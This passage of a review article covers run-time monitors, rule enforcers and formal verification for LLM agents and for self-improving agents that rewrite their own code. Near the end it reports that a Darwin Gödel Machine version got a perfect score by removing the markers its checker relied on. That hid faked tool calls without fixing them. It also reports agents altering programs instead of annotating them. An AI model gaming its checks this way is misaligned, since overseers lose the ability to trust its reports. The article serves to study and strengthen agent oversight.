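Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The developer gives it a few states, such as understanding the bug, collecting information, trying a fix, success and failure. Storm can then compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of steps to finish. If this number becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the program could stop it before it exceeds its budget.

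The words "maximum" and "minimum" matter, because a Markov decision process leaves the choice of tool open. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose the first choice leads to a fix in 20% of cases and the second in 60%. The agent then succeeds with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.30,$$

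but the maximum probability of success is 0.60, because it assumes the better tool every time. An operator who relied on that figure would expect twice as many fixes as the agent delivers. To predict what this agent will do, the model also has to include how often it chooses each tool, which turns it into a Markov chain.

Koohestani writes that run-time verification avoids state explosion. Here it does so because the developer has defined a handful of states that leave out nearly everything in the conversation, and their number doesn't grow however long the agent works. The drawback is that a bug that is trivial to fix and one that is almost impossible to fix both put the agent in the state "trying a fix", so the model predicts the same chance of success for both.

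AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani lists the hand-made states as a limitation and expects that re-checking the whole model will add considerable overhead for complex agents. The paper doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate or whether they make an agent safer.

### Learning the states as well

Hand-made states also need revising whenever the agent's tools or memory change. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *TriCEGAR* to derive the states from the logs. At each tool call, their program records selected variables, such as the number of steps so far and whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf is one state of the model. The method in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) also grouped logged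 states by yes-or-no conditions.

The program chooses the question that tells it most about which tool the agent will use next. It measures this by the drop in entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next tool in bits. Suppose that in 100 snapshots the agent went on to run tests 50 times and to commit its changes 50 times, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The question "have the tests passed?" splits the snapshots into two groups of 50. In one group 45 snapshots lead to a commit, and in the other 45 lead to more tests. The uncertainty within each group is

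$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the question is worth about 0.53 bits. If no question gains more than a set minimum, the branch ends in a leaf.

The tree is supposed to improve through a version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. When Storm finds a path that violates the property, the program looks for a recorded run that followed the same path. If it finds one, the violation is real. Otherwise, it treats the path as spurious, finds the leaf where the path departs from the recorded runs, and splits that leaf with another question.

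In the original method, a path was "spurious" if the real model could not follow it. Here there is no real model to replay the path on, so "spurious" means only that no recorded run has followed it yet. A genuine danger that hasn't happened so far therefore looks the same as an error of the abstraction. A successful check shows that all the recorded runs satisfied the property, but Koohestani and colleagues say that the abstraction may miss behaviour nobody has observed.

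State explosion can return as the tree grows. If each of 20 variables supplies one question, the tree can have up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, leaves. The designers therefore limit its depth and the number of leaves. The log also limits the number of leaves, because every leaf must contain at least one snapshot. The data becomes too sparse to estimate the model's probabilities long before the model becomes too large for Storm. For example, 10,000 logged steps spread over 8 leaves and 5 tools give an average of 250 observations for each combination. With 1,024 leaves the average is about two, which is far too few to estimate a probability reliably.

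This refinement is untested because the prototype doesn't include it yet. The prototype builds the first tree, rebuilds it periodically from newer logs and sends the resulting model to Storm. Koohestani and colleagues suggest issuing a warning when the *minimum* probability of failure exceeds a limit, which has the same weakness as using the maximum probability of success. In the example above, that minimum is 40%, but the agent fails 70% of the time.

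The prototype also checks for unusual runs. It calculates a run's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its transitions, and compares this with the likelihoods of earlier runs after the same number of steps, since any run becomes less likely as it gets longer. Koohestani and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ordinary sequences of random file operations and 1,000 with anomalies added. The prototype detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms for the second kind. They don't report the rates. An unusual run may be harmless, and the check would miss an agent that always skips the tests before committing its changes, because its earlier runs would have skipped them too.

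### Predicting a violation before it happens

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, uses a Markov chain, so its predictions reflect the agent's habits. It takes the chain's states from the safety rule. One rule is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule contains three conditions: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for more than ten minutes. These have at most eight combinations, and the system drops the impossible ones.

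The system learns the chain from recorded runs before the robot enters service. A step that never occurred in the recordings may still be possible, so the system adds one imaginary observation of each step a designer considers possible. If the robot has been in a state 100 times and four states could come next, a next state that never occurred in the recordings gets a probability of 1/104 instead of zero.

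At run time, the monitor finds the robot's current state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky step, but the robot may ignore it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, learning each task's chain from 30 runs. Their agent was based on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than those of late 2026.

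| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop if below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.63% to 14.07% of runs, and the agent still completed about four-fifths as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented more unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by 82%. Stopping ends runs that might have finished safely, because the agent cannot turn off the stove and carry on as it can after a warning.

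The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic rules set deadlines, such as requiring the car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light, so the state includes a countdown, as in the deadline monitors described earlier. The table gives the average warning time, in seconds, before each violation.

| Scenario | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
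|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False-alarm rate on safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

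At the setting that gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the alarm was uninformative. Only the first column could be useful in practice, and its warnings range from a hundredth of a second to almost 16 seconds. One check takes about a tenth of a second, so the shortest warning would arrive too late.

### What the statistical guarantee requires

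Wang and colleagues also give a guarantee of the kind that statisticians call "probably approximately correct". If $p$ is the true probability that a run stays safe and $\hat p$ is the one calculated from the learned chain, then with enough data

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

They use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. That is a wide margin for a safety monitor, because an estimated 0.9 probability of staying safe would be compatible with a true risk anywhere from zero to 20%.

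The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs come from the same process as the later ones, and that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state. It also requires enough visits to every state, which takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The full guarantee is not achievable for driving, because the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, so the runs contain few examples of what happens when it leaves. A weaker version needs only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that unobserved transitions cannot occur.

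In both tests, Wang and colleagues learned the chains from 30 runs, too few for the guarantee to apply to any of the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this and say they chose the small number deliberately, to find out whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data. The 65.37% reduction is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Rare events, lost history and changing agents

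The worst accidents tend to be rare, so they are the events most likely to be missing from the recordings. An event that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of 30 recordings ($0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$). In that case, TriCEGAR gives it a probability of zero. ProbGuard's imaginary observations help if the event is an unseen step between two known states. If the event leads to a state that appears in none of the recordings, the learned chain doesn't contain that state, and the monitor has no basis for a prediction.

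More data doesn't help if the states leave out something important. For example, the kitchen rule's three conditions record whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, but not how long it has been away. A robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so the monitor calculates the same risk for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors. Recording each minute separately would solve the problem for this rule but turn one state into ten, and doing the same for several appliances would multiply the states again.

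ProbGuard looks up probabilities it has calculated in advance, but its checks still take longer as the number of states grows. A check took 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16 and less than 50 with 32. These times are negligible compared with the seconds a language model may take to answer. But each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, and Wang and colleagues call scalability a key challenge.

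ProbGuard doesn't update its chain after deployment, so if the agent learns from experience or its supplier installs a new version, the monitor keeps predicting the old agent's behaviour. The monitor's warnings may also change how the agent behaves, and the chain was learned from runs that contained no warnings.

AgentGuard keeps updating its model, but old observations can outweigh new ones, as they did in Rafiq's tests of web services. A changed agent's runs would tend to be improbable under the old model, so likelihoods like those in TriCEGAR could give an earlier sign of the change, though they couldn't show whether it was for the worse.

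### Checking rules before each action

A rule-based monitor avoids these problems because it only compares each proposed action with a list of rules. It makes no predictions, so it needs no model of the agent and works the same way after the agent has changed. AgentSpec (2025) lets developers write such rules and choose what happens when an action breaks one, such as blocking the action. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and that evaluating a rule takes milliseconds.

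Many rules concern the order of actions. An agent for an online shop, for example, must identify a customer before it opens the customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Agent-C records the tool calls so far and their results. While the language model is writing the next call, Agent-C translates the rules, this record and the proposed call into a logical formula. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to statements about things like numbers, then determines whether the call would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the language model write a different call. It can go back and change a single argument if the model is open, but it has to request a whole new call from commercial models, because their suppliers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens.

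A rule also has to refer to the right object. Agent-C's rule lets the agent open an order only if it belongs to the customer the agent has identified. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the same principle to agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. If a skill requires the agent to validate data before using it, the monitor works out which item the agent is about to use and searches the trace for a validation of that same item.

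Some rules depend on more than the order of actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each clause of a written policy into parts about place, time and the meaning of a text. In its main example, an agent plans medical evacuations for an army. Aircraft with the protective medical marking must carry nothing outside their medical function. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Each step is allowed on its own, but the free-text part of the amended cargo list mentions ammunition. To refuse the crossing, a monitor has to combine that text with the earlier request for the marking and the aircraft's position.

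A separate monitor checks each part of the clause, and the system combines the monitors' verdicts. Since a program that interprets text can be wrong, the verdicts distinguish "violated" from "probably violated". The system first tries each action on a copy of its model of the world, and carries it out only if the combined verdict allows it. For places, this involves a reachability search that covers only a graph of places and connections, so it stays small however complicated the language model is. If the agent tries to open a data connection through which a patient's record could reach an unauthorised computer, the system can refuse the connection before any record has moved.

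In simulations, the combined monitors stopped every attack without a false alarm, while using any one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks succeed. An agent that didn't know the policy broke it in most missions without the monitors and in none with them. After a refusal, the agent still reached a permissible outcome four times out of five. The protection can fail if some of the agent's tools bypass the monitors or if somebody can forge the evidence the monitors read.

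Somebody also has to write the rules. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models could translate ordinary language into Agent-C's notation, but results for a related task are a reason for caution. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions of planning problems. Its grammar was correct in 96.1% of cases but its meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models may do much better, but if a rule is mistranslated, the monitor will still enforce the wrong rule without producing an error message.

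### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't finish the user's task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured both on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They ran 2,970 episodes with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some of them a verifier examined each proposed action before the agent could carry it out. Their main measure is the safe success rate,

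$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,(1 - v_i),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 if it broke a rule at any point along the way.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The paper's introduction gives the 94% as a share of episodes instead of actions. After a rejection, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the more complex shop tasks. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

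The verifier in this experiment was the same small language model that had proposed the action, working from a different prompt. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal so that the episode could continue. The experiment therefore tested a fallible verifier that could be overruled, and strict enforcement might have a different effect.

Kamath and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark and got the opposite result. With Agent-C, GPT-5's conformance to the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and task success from 71.8% to 75.2%. Their measure of success counts only tasks completed within the rules, so it resembles the safe success rate. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents previously completed by breaking a rule and, with Agent-C, completed within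 the rules.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far more capable than the two small models, which could explain much of the difference. But the kind of checker seems to matter too. Kamath and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the shop tasks. Without any checks, it completed 25.52% of them within the rules. AgentSpec and Agent-C, which both use formal rules, raised this to 37.39% and 53.31% respectively, while DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, lowered it to 9.57%. Agent-C may have done better than AgentSpec because it helps the language model find a permissible action after rejecting a forbidden one.

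Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the certainty of nine main claims in this field, and seven received the lowest rating, "very low". The seven include both sides of this disagreement, that enforcement reduces safe success and that it can achieve 100% conformance, as well as ProbGuard's warning times. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, so further studies will probably change the figures substantially. A single counterexample can show that blocking unsafe actions doesn't always lead to safe completion, but not how common the problem is.

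One person did the review's original screening, and a repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten earlier studies that the review had missed, including AgentGuard. The review also gives ProbGuard's task completion rate as 80.4%, but the rate was 47.74%, and 80.4% is the share of the unmonitored agent's completions that remained with ProbGuard. The two claims that received a better rating, "moderate", concern how unsafe agents are without enforcement and how often language models write grammatically valid formulas, not whether a monitor works.

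## Agents that rewrite their own code or configuration

An agent that can write software can also edit the software it runs on. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a strict rule for such edits. A Gödel machine may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility.

### What a Gödel machine has to prove

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the search program itself. The utility $u$ is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search program produces candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves, for some rewrite,

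$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the old code}).$$

The machine then switches to the new code. Keeping the old code would mean continuing the search, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

Besides ordinary mathematics, the proof needs axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory,
- what reward each input brings, and what actions and computation cost,
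- how the environment may respond,
- the code the machine starts with,
- the utility function.

A Gödel machine doesn't have to search every state, because one proof can cover any number of them, but it has to search an exploding number of possible proofs. Its initial search program runs small programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the small program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about $10^{-20}$. If that program could find the proof in one second on its own, the search could take about three trillion years. This slowdown is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect Schmidhuber's theorem that the search is asymptotically optimal.

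Some rewrites are easy to prove worthwhile, such as an edit that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make. But the value of most changes depends on facts that nobody can state as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent built on a language model. The tool may help the agent or confuse it, depending on the task and on the model's training.

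Better axioms would not remove every obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on gates, which are programs that decide which updates to accept. No gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate can still be safe if it rejects some good updates, or exact about a limited question, such as how many of 200 listed tasks an update solves within an hour.

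### Trials instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine then used experiments in place of the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it rewrites its own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, built around a fixed language model, and keeps an archive of its later versions. In each round it picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, even if it scores worse than its parent. On the benchmark SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and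 ranks among the top two goes on to 200 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from changes such as adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

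The 50% score is probably a little too high, because picking the best of many versions favours lucky ones. On 200 tasks, the standard error alone is about 3.5 percentage points. But luck can't explain most of the improvement. The version developed on SWE-bench had never trained on Polyglot tasks, yet it scored 28.9% on them, about twice the original agent's score.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works.

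### MOSS: rewriting an agent in everyday use

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to OpenClaw, an assistant that people use through chat services. Most self-improving assistants edit only their prompts, notes and stored skills. MOSS also edits the harness, the code that surrounds the language model and routes messages, runs tools and keeps track of conversations. Cai and colleagues argue that changing the prompt cannot repair a fault in that code.

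MOSS collects conversations that went badly, either by scanning recent ones or because a user complained. It then works through seven stages:

1. Locate the likely cause.
2. Plan a fix.
3. Review the plan.
4. Write the code.
5. Review the code.
6. Score the new version on the tasks that failed.
7. Decide whether to stop or begin another round.

An external coding agent, such as Claude Code, carries out each stage, while a fixed program controls their order. Before stage 6, MOSS starts temporary copies of the new version in isolated containers, with no access to the live assistant or its users' data. The copies attempt each failed task several times, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. The evaluator scores each task on four to seven criteria that it chose before the first rewrite.

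MOSS promotes a new version only if stage 7 returns the verdict "converged" and the user agrees. It then replaces the running program, keeps the user's data, and checks the new version's health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If the new version passes three checks in a row, MOSS confirms it; otherwise, MOSS restores the last good version.

These conditions are weaker than they may seem. "Converged" normally means that the new version fixes the failures, but MOSS can also return it when further rounds stop bringing improvement. The health checks test whether the program is running and responding, but don't test whether it behaves well. Restoring the old code can't recall a message the new version has already sent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends authorisation and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

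Cai and colleagues tested one round on two kinds of audit, each in Chinese and English. The scores are averages of three trials, and 0.75 is a pass.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Support deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Stock orders, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Stock orders, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The rewrite added 177 lines to three files. The assistant had been combining several lookups in one command and then mixing up the results, so the new code blocks such commands. This fixes a real fault, but only one task reached the pass mark on average, and the same four tasks served to develop the fix and to test it. Cai and colleagues report no results for tasks that the assistant already handled well, so the rewrite may have made it worse at some of those. User approval was automatic in this test.

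### AgentBetta: changing only the configuration

*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) changes an agent's configuration but not its code. The configuration includes the choice of language model, the text given to the model, its tools, permissions and memory, and limits on resources, time and interaction. The agent starts with a modest configuration and attempts the task. A verifier then returns pass, fail or indeterminate, using executable tests where they exist and a separate evaluator where they don't. The indeterminate verdict prevents missing evidence from counting as success.

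After a fail or an indeterminate verdict, a diagnostic program identifies the inadequate setting and expands only that one. It can request a new permission but cannot grant it. After a pass, AgentBetta can repeat the task in a safe test environment with one setting reduced, and keep the reduction if the task still passes.

On 58 test tasks that used a deterministic stand-in for the language model, AgentBetta passed 91.38%, while an agent with everything switched on passed 93.10%. AgentBetta's median configuration had no tools and an eighth as much text as the full agent, which had five tools. Without the diagnosis, AgentBetta passed 15.52%. Because of the stand-in, these tasks tested the adjustment method and not a working agent. With a real model on eight software repairs, attempted twice each, AgentBetta succeeded in one of 16 runs, while SWE-agent, a specialised coding agent, succeeded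 in 12.

Of 2,393 attempts to reduce a setting after a pass, 56.41% still passed. None of them reduced permissions, which may matter more for safety than any other setting.

### What a clean test establishes

| Check | What a positive result covers | After a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or exhaustive search | every behaviour that the axioms or model allow | needs repeating, unless the proof already covers the rewrite |
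| Trials of a new version | the sampled tasks and, statistically, others like them | needs repeating |
| Verdict on the current run | that run | the next run needs its own verdict |

Simple arithmetic shows how much trials can establish. If a version fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

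$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

MOSS's new version passed all three trials on the English stock task, but that result is still compatible with a 63% failure rate on the task. As in statistical model checking, the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but ruling out rare failures takes many trials.

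The result also applies to only one version. Suppose an agent produces 80 versions, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and each version is tested in 3,000 trials. Each has about a 5% chance of passing every trial, so the chance that at least one does is about 98%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% takes about 7,400 trials per version, or 590,000 in all. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each version on at most 200 tasks, and a run still took about two weeks.

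If an agent never stops rewriting itself, even a small fixed risk of wrongly accepting each version will eventually let a bad one through. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires these risks to add up to a finite total, so the standard for acceptance must become stricter over time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) adds that each comparison of versions needs fresh tests, with an allowance for differences between the tests and real use. Reusing the same tasks gradually selects versions that suit those tasks.

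### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the language model wrote out a made-up tool call and result instead of using the tool. The agent's code added markers whenever a tool ran, so the checker flagged a call as fake if the markers appeared in the model's own text. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one version soon got a perfect score by removing them, which hid the fault from the checker without fixing it.

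Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when they didn't hide the checker's code from the agent. Even when they hid it, the agent could still alter the evidence that the checker relied on, so both the code and the evidence have to be out of the agent's reach.

The specification has to stay out of the agent's reach. An agent that must prove "I never open another customer's order" could weaken that requirement until it is easy to prove. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which agents had to add annotations that would let a verifier prove a program correct, and some changed the program instead. *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes that every change come with a statement of the properties it preserves, a test that could refute that statement, and the conditions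 for undoing the change. This helps only if the agent can't rewrite the statement to fit the change.

Several systems enforce this separation. AgentBetta's language model cannot change the verifier, the acceptance thresholds or the permission limits. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own methods for finding mathematical proofs, but a fixed program checks every proof with the Lean proof assistant. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that never has access to the grading code, and whose edits fail automatically if they change a single byte of a protected file. Even so, two graders written by the operator remained exploitable for a full round. Protecting a checker doesn't make it correct, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the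 true score.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher. His design can allow this because the proof that justifies a rewrite has to account for everything the new searcher will do later. Choosing rewrites by trial doesn't offer this protection, since a version that weakens its checker may score higher.

### Proofs that survive a rewrite

Proving that a rewrite preserves one property is often much easier than proving that it is an improvement. In SEVerA, a language model writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Whenever one of these programs calls a model, a guard tests the output against a stated condition and calls the model again if the output fails. After a fixed number of failures, the guard runs a simple fallback program that Dafny has already proved correct. For example, if the output must be a number between two limits,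 the fallback moves an out-of-range number to the nearer limit.

Dafny proves that the whole program meets its specification for every valid input, using conditions that hold whatever the model produces. Rewriting the program requires a new proof, but retraining the model doesn't.

The proof assumes that the library functions match their descriptions, always finish and have no side effects, and that the checking functions are correct. Banerjee and colleagues found no violations in four kinds of task. On simulated airline customer service, their agent completed 52.6% of tasks using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and did better than Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a fallback may satisfy the specification without being useful. In the annotation task, for example, the fallback returns the program unchanged.

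*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what agents can do in a system written in Lean, which the agents extend with programs in the same language. Every operation on files or the network requires a token, which the system issues only for permissions that the agent already has. The theorems show, among other things, that an agent cannot create another agent with more permissions than its own, and that the programs it adds use only approved operations. If a change to the system breaks a theorem, the system no longer compiles.

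Eisenach and colleagues list what the proofs leave out. The build process, rather than a theorem, prevents agents from forging tokens, and the check on added programs covers only the functions those programs name directly. The theorems also don't cover how well an agent uses its permissions, so an agent allowed to edit a folder can still fill it with nonsense.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) uses exhaustive model checking to show that no action happens without a single-use token issued for it. The model has only 291 reachable states because it includes approvals, tokens and stop commands but leaves out the language model. When Soni deliberately broke the model, the checker found a four-step way around the token. The agent system may tighten its own rules, but a person has to approve any loosening. Tightening only removes behaviour, like the deletions in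 Gordon's plans.

The main safety properties stayed unchanged through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. These releases were mostly a developer's work, so they are weaker evidence about a system that rewrites itself freely. Soni replayed a million synthetic traces to test whether the code matches the model. The model accepted all of them, but an untested trace could still reveal a difference.
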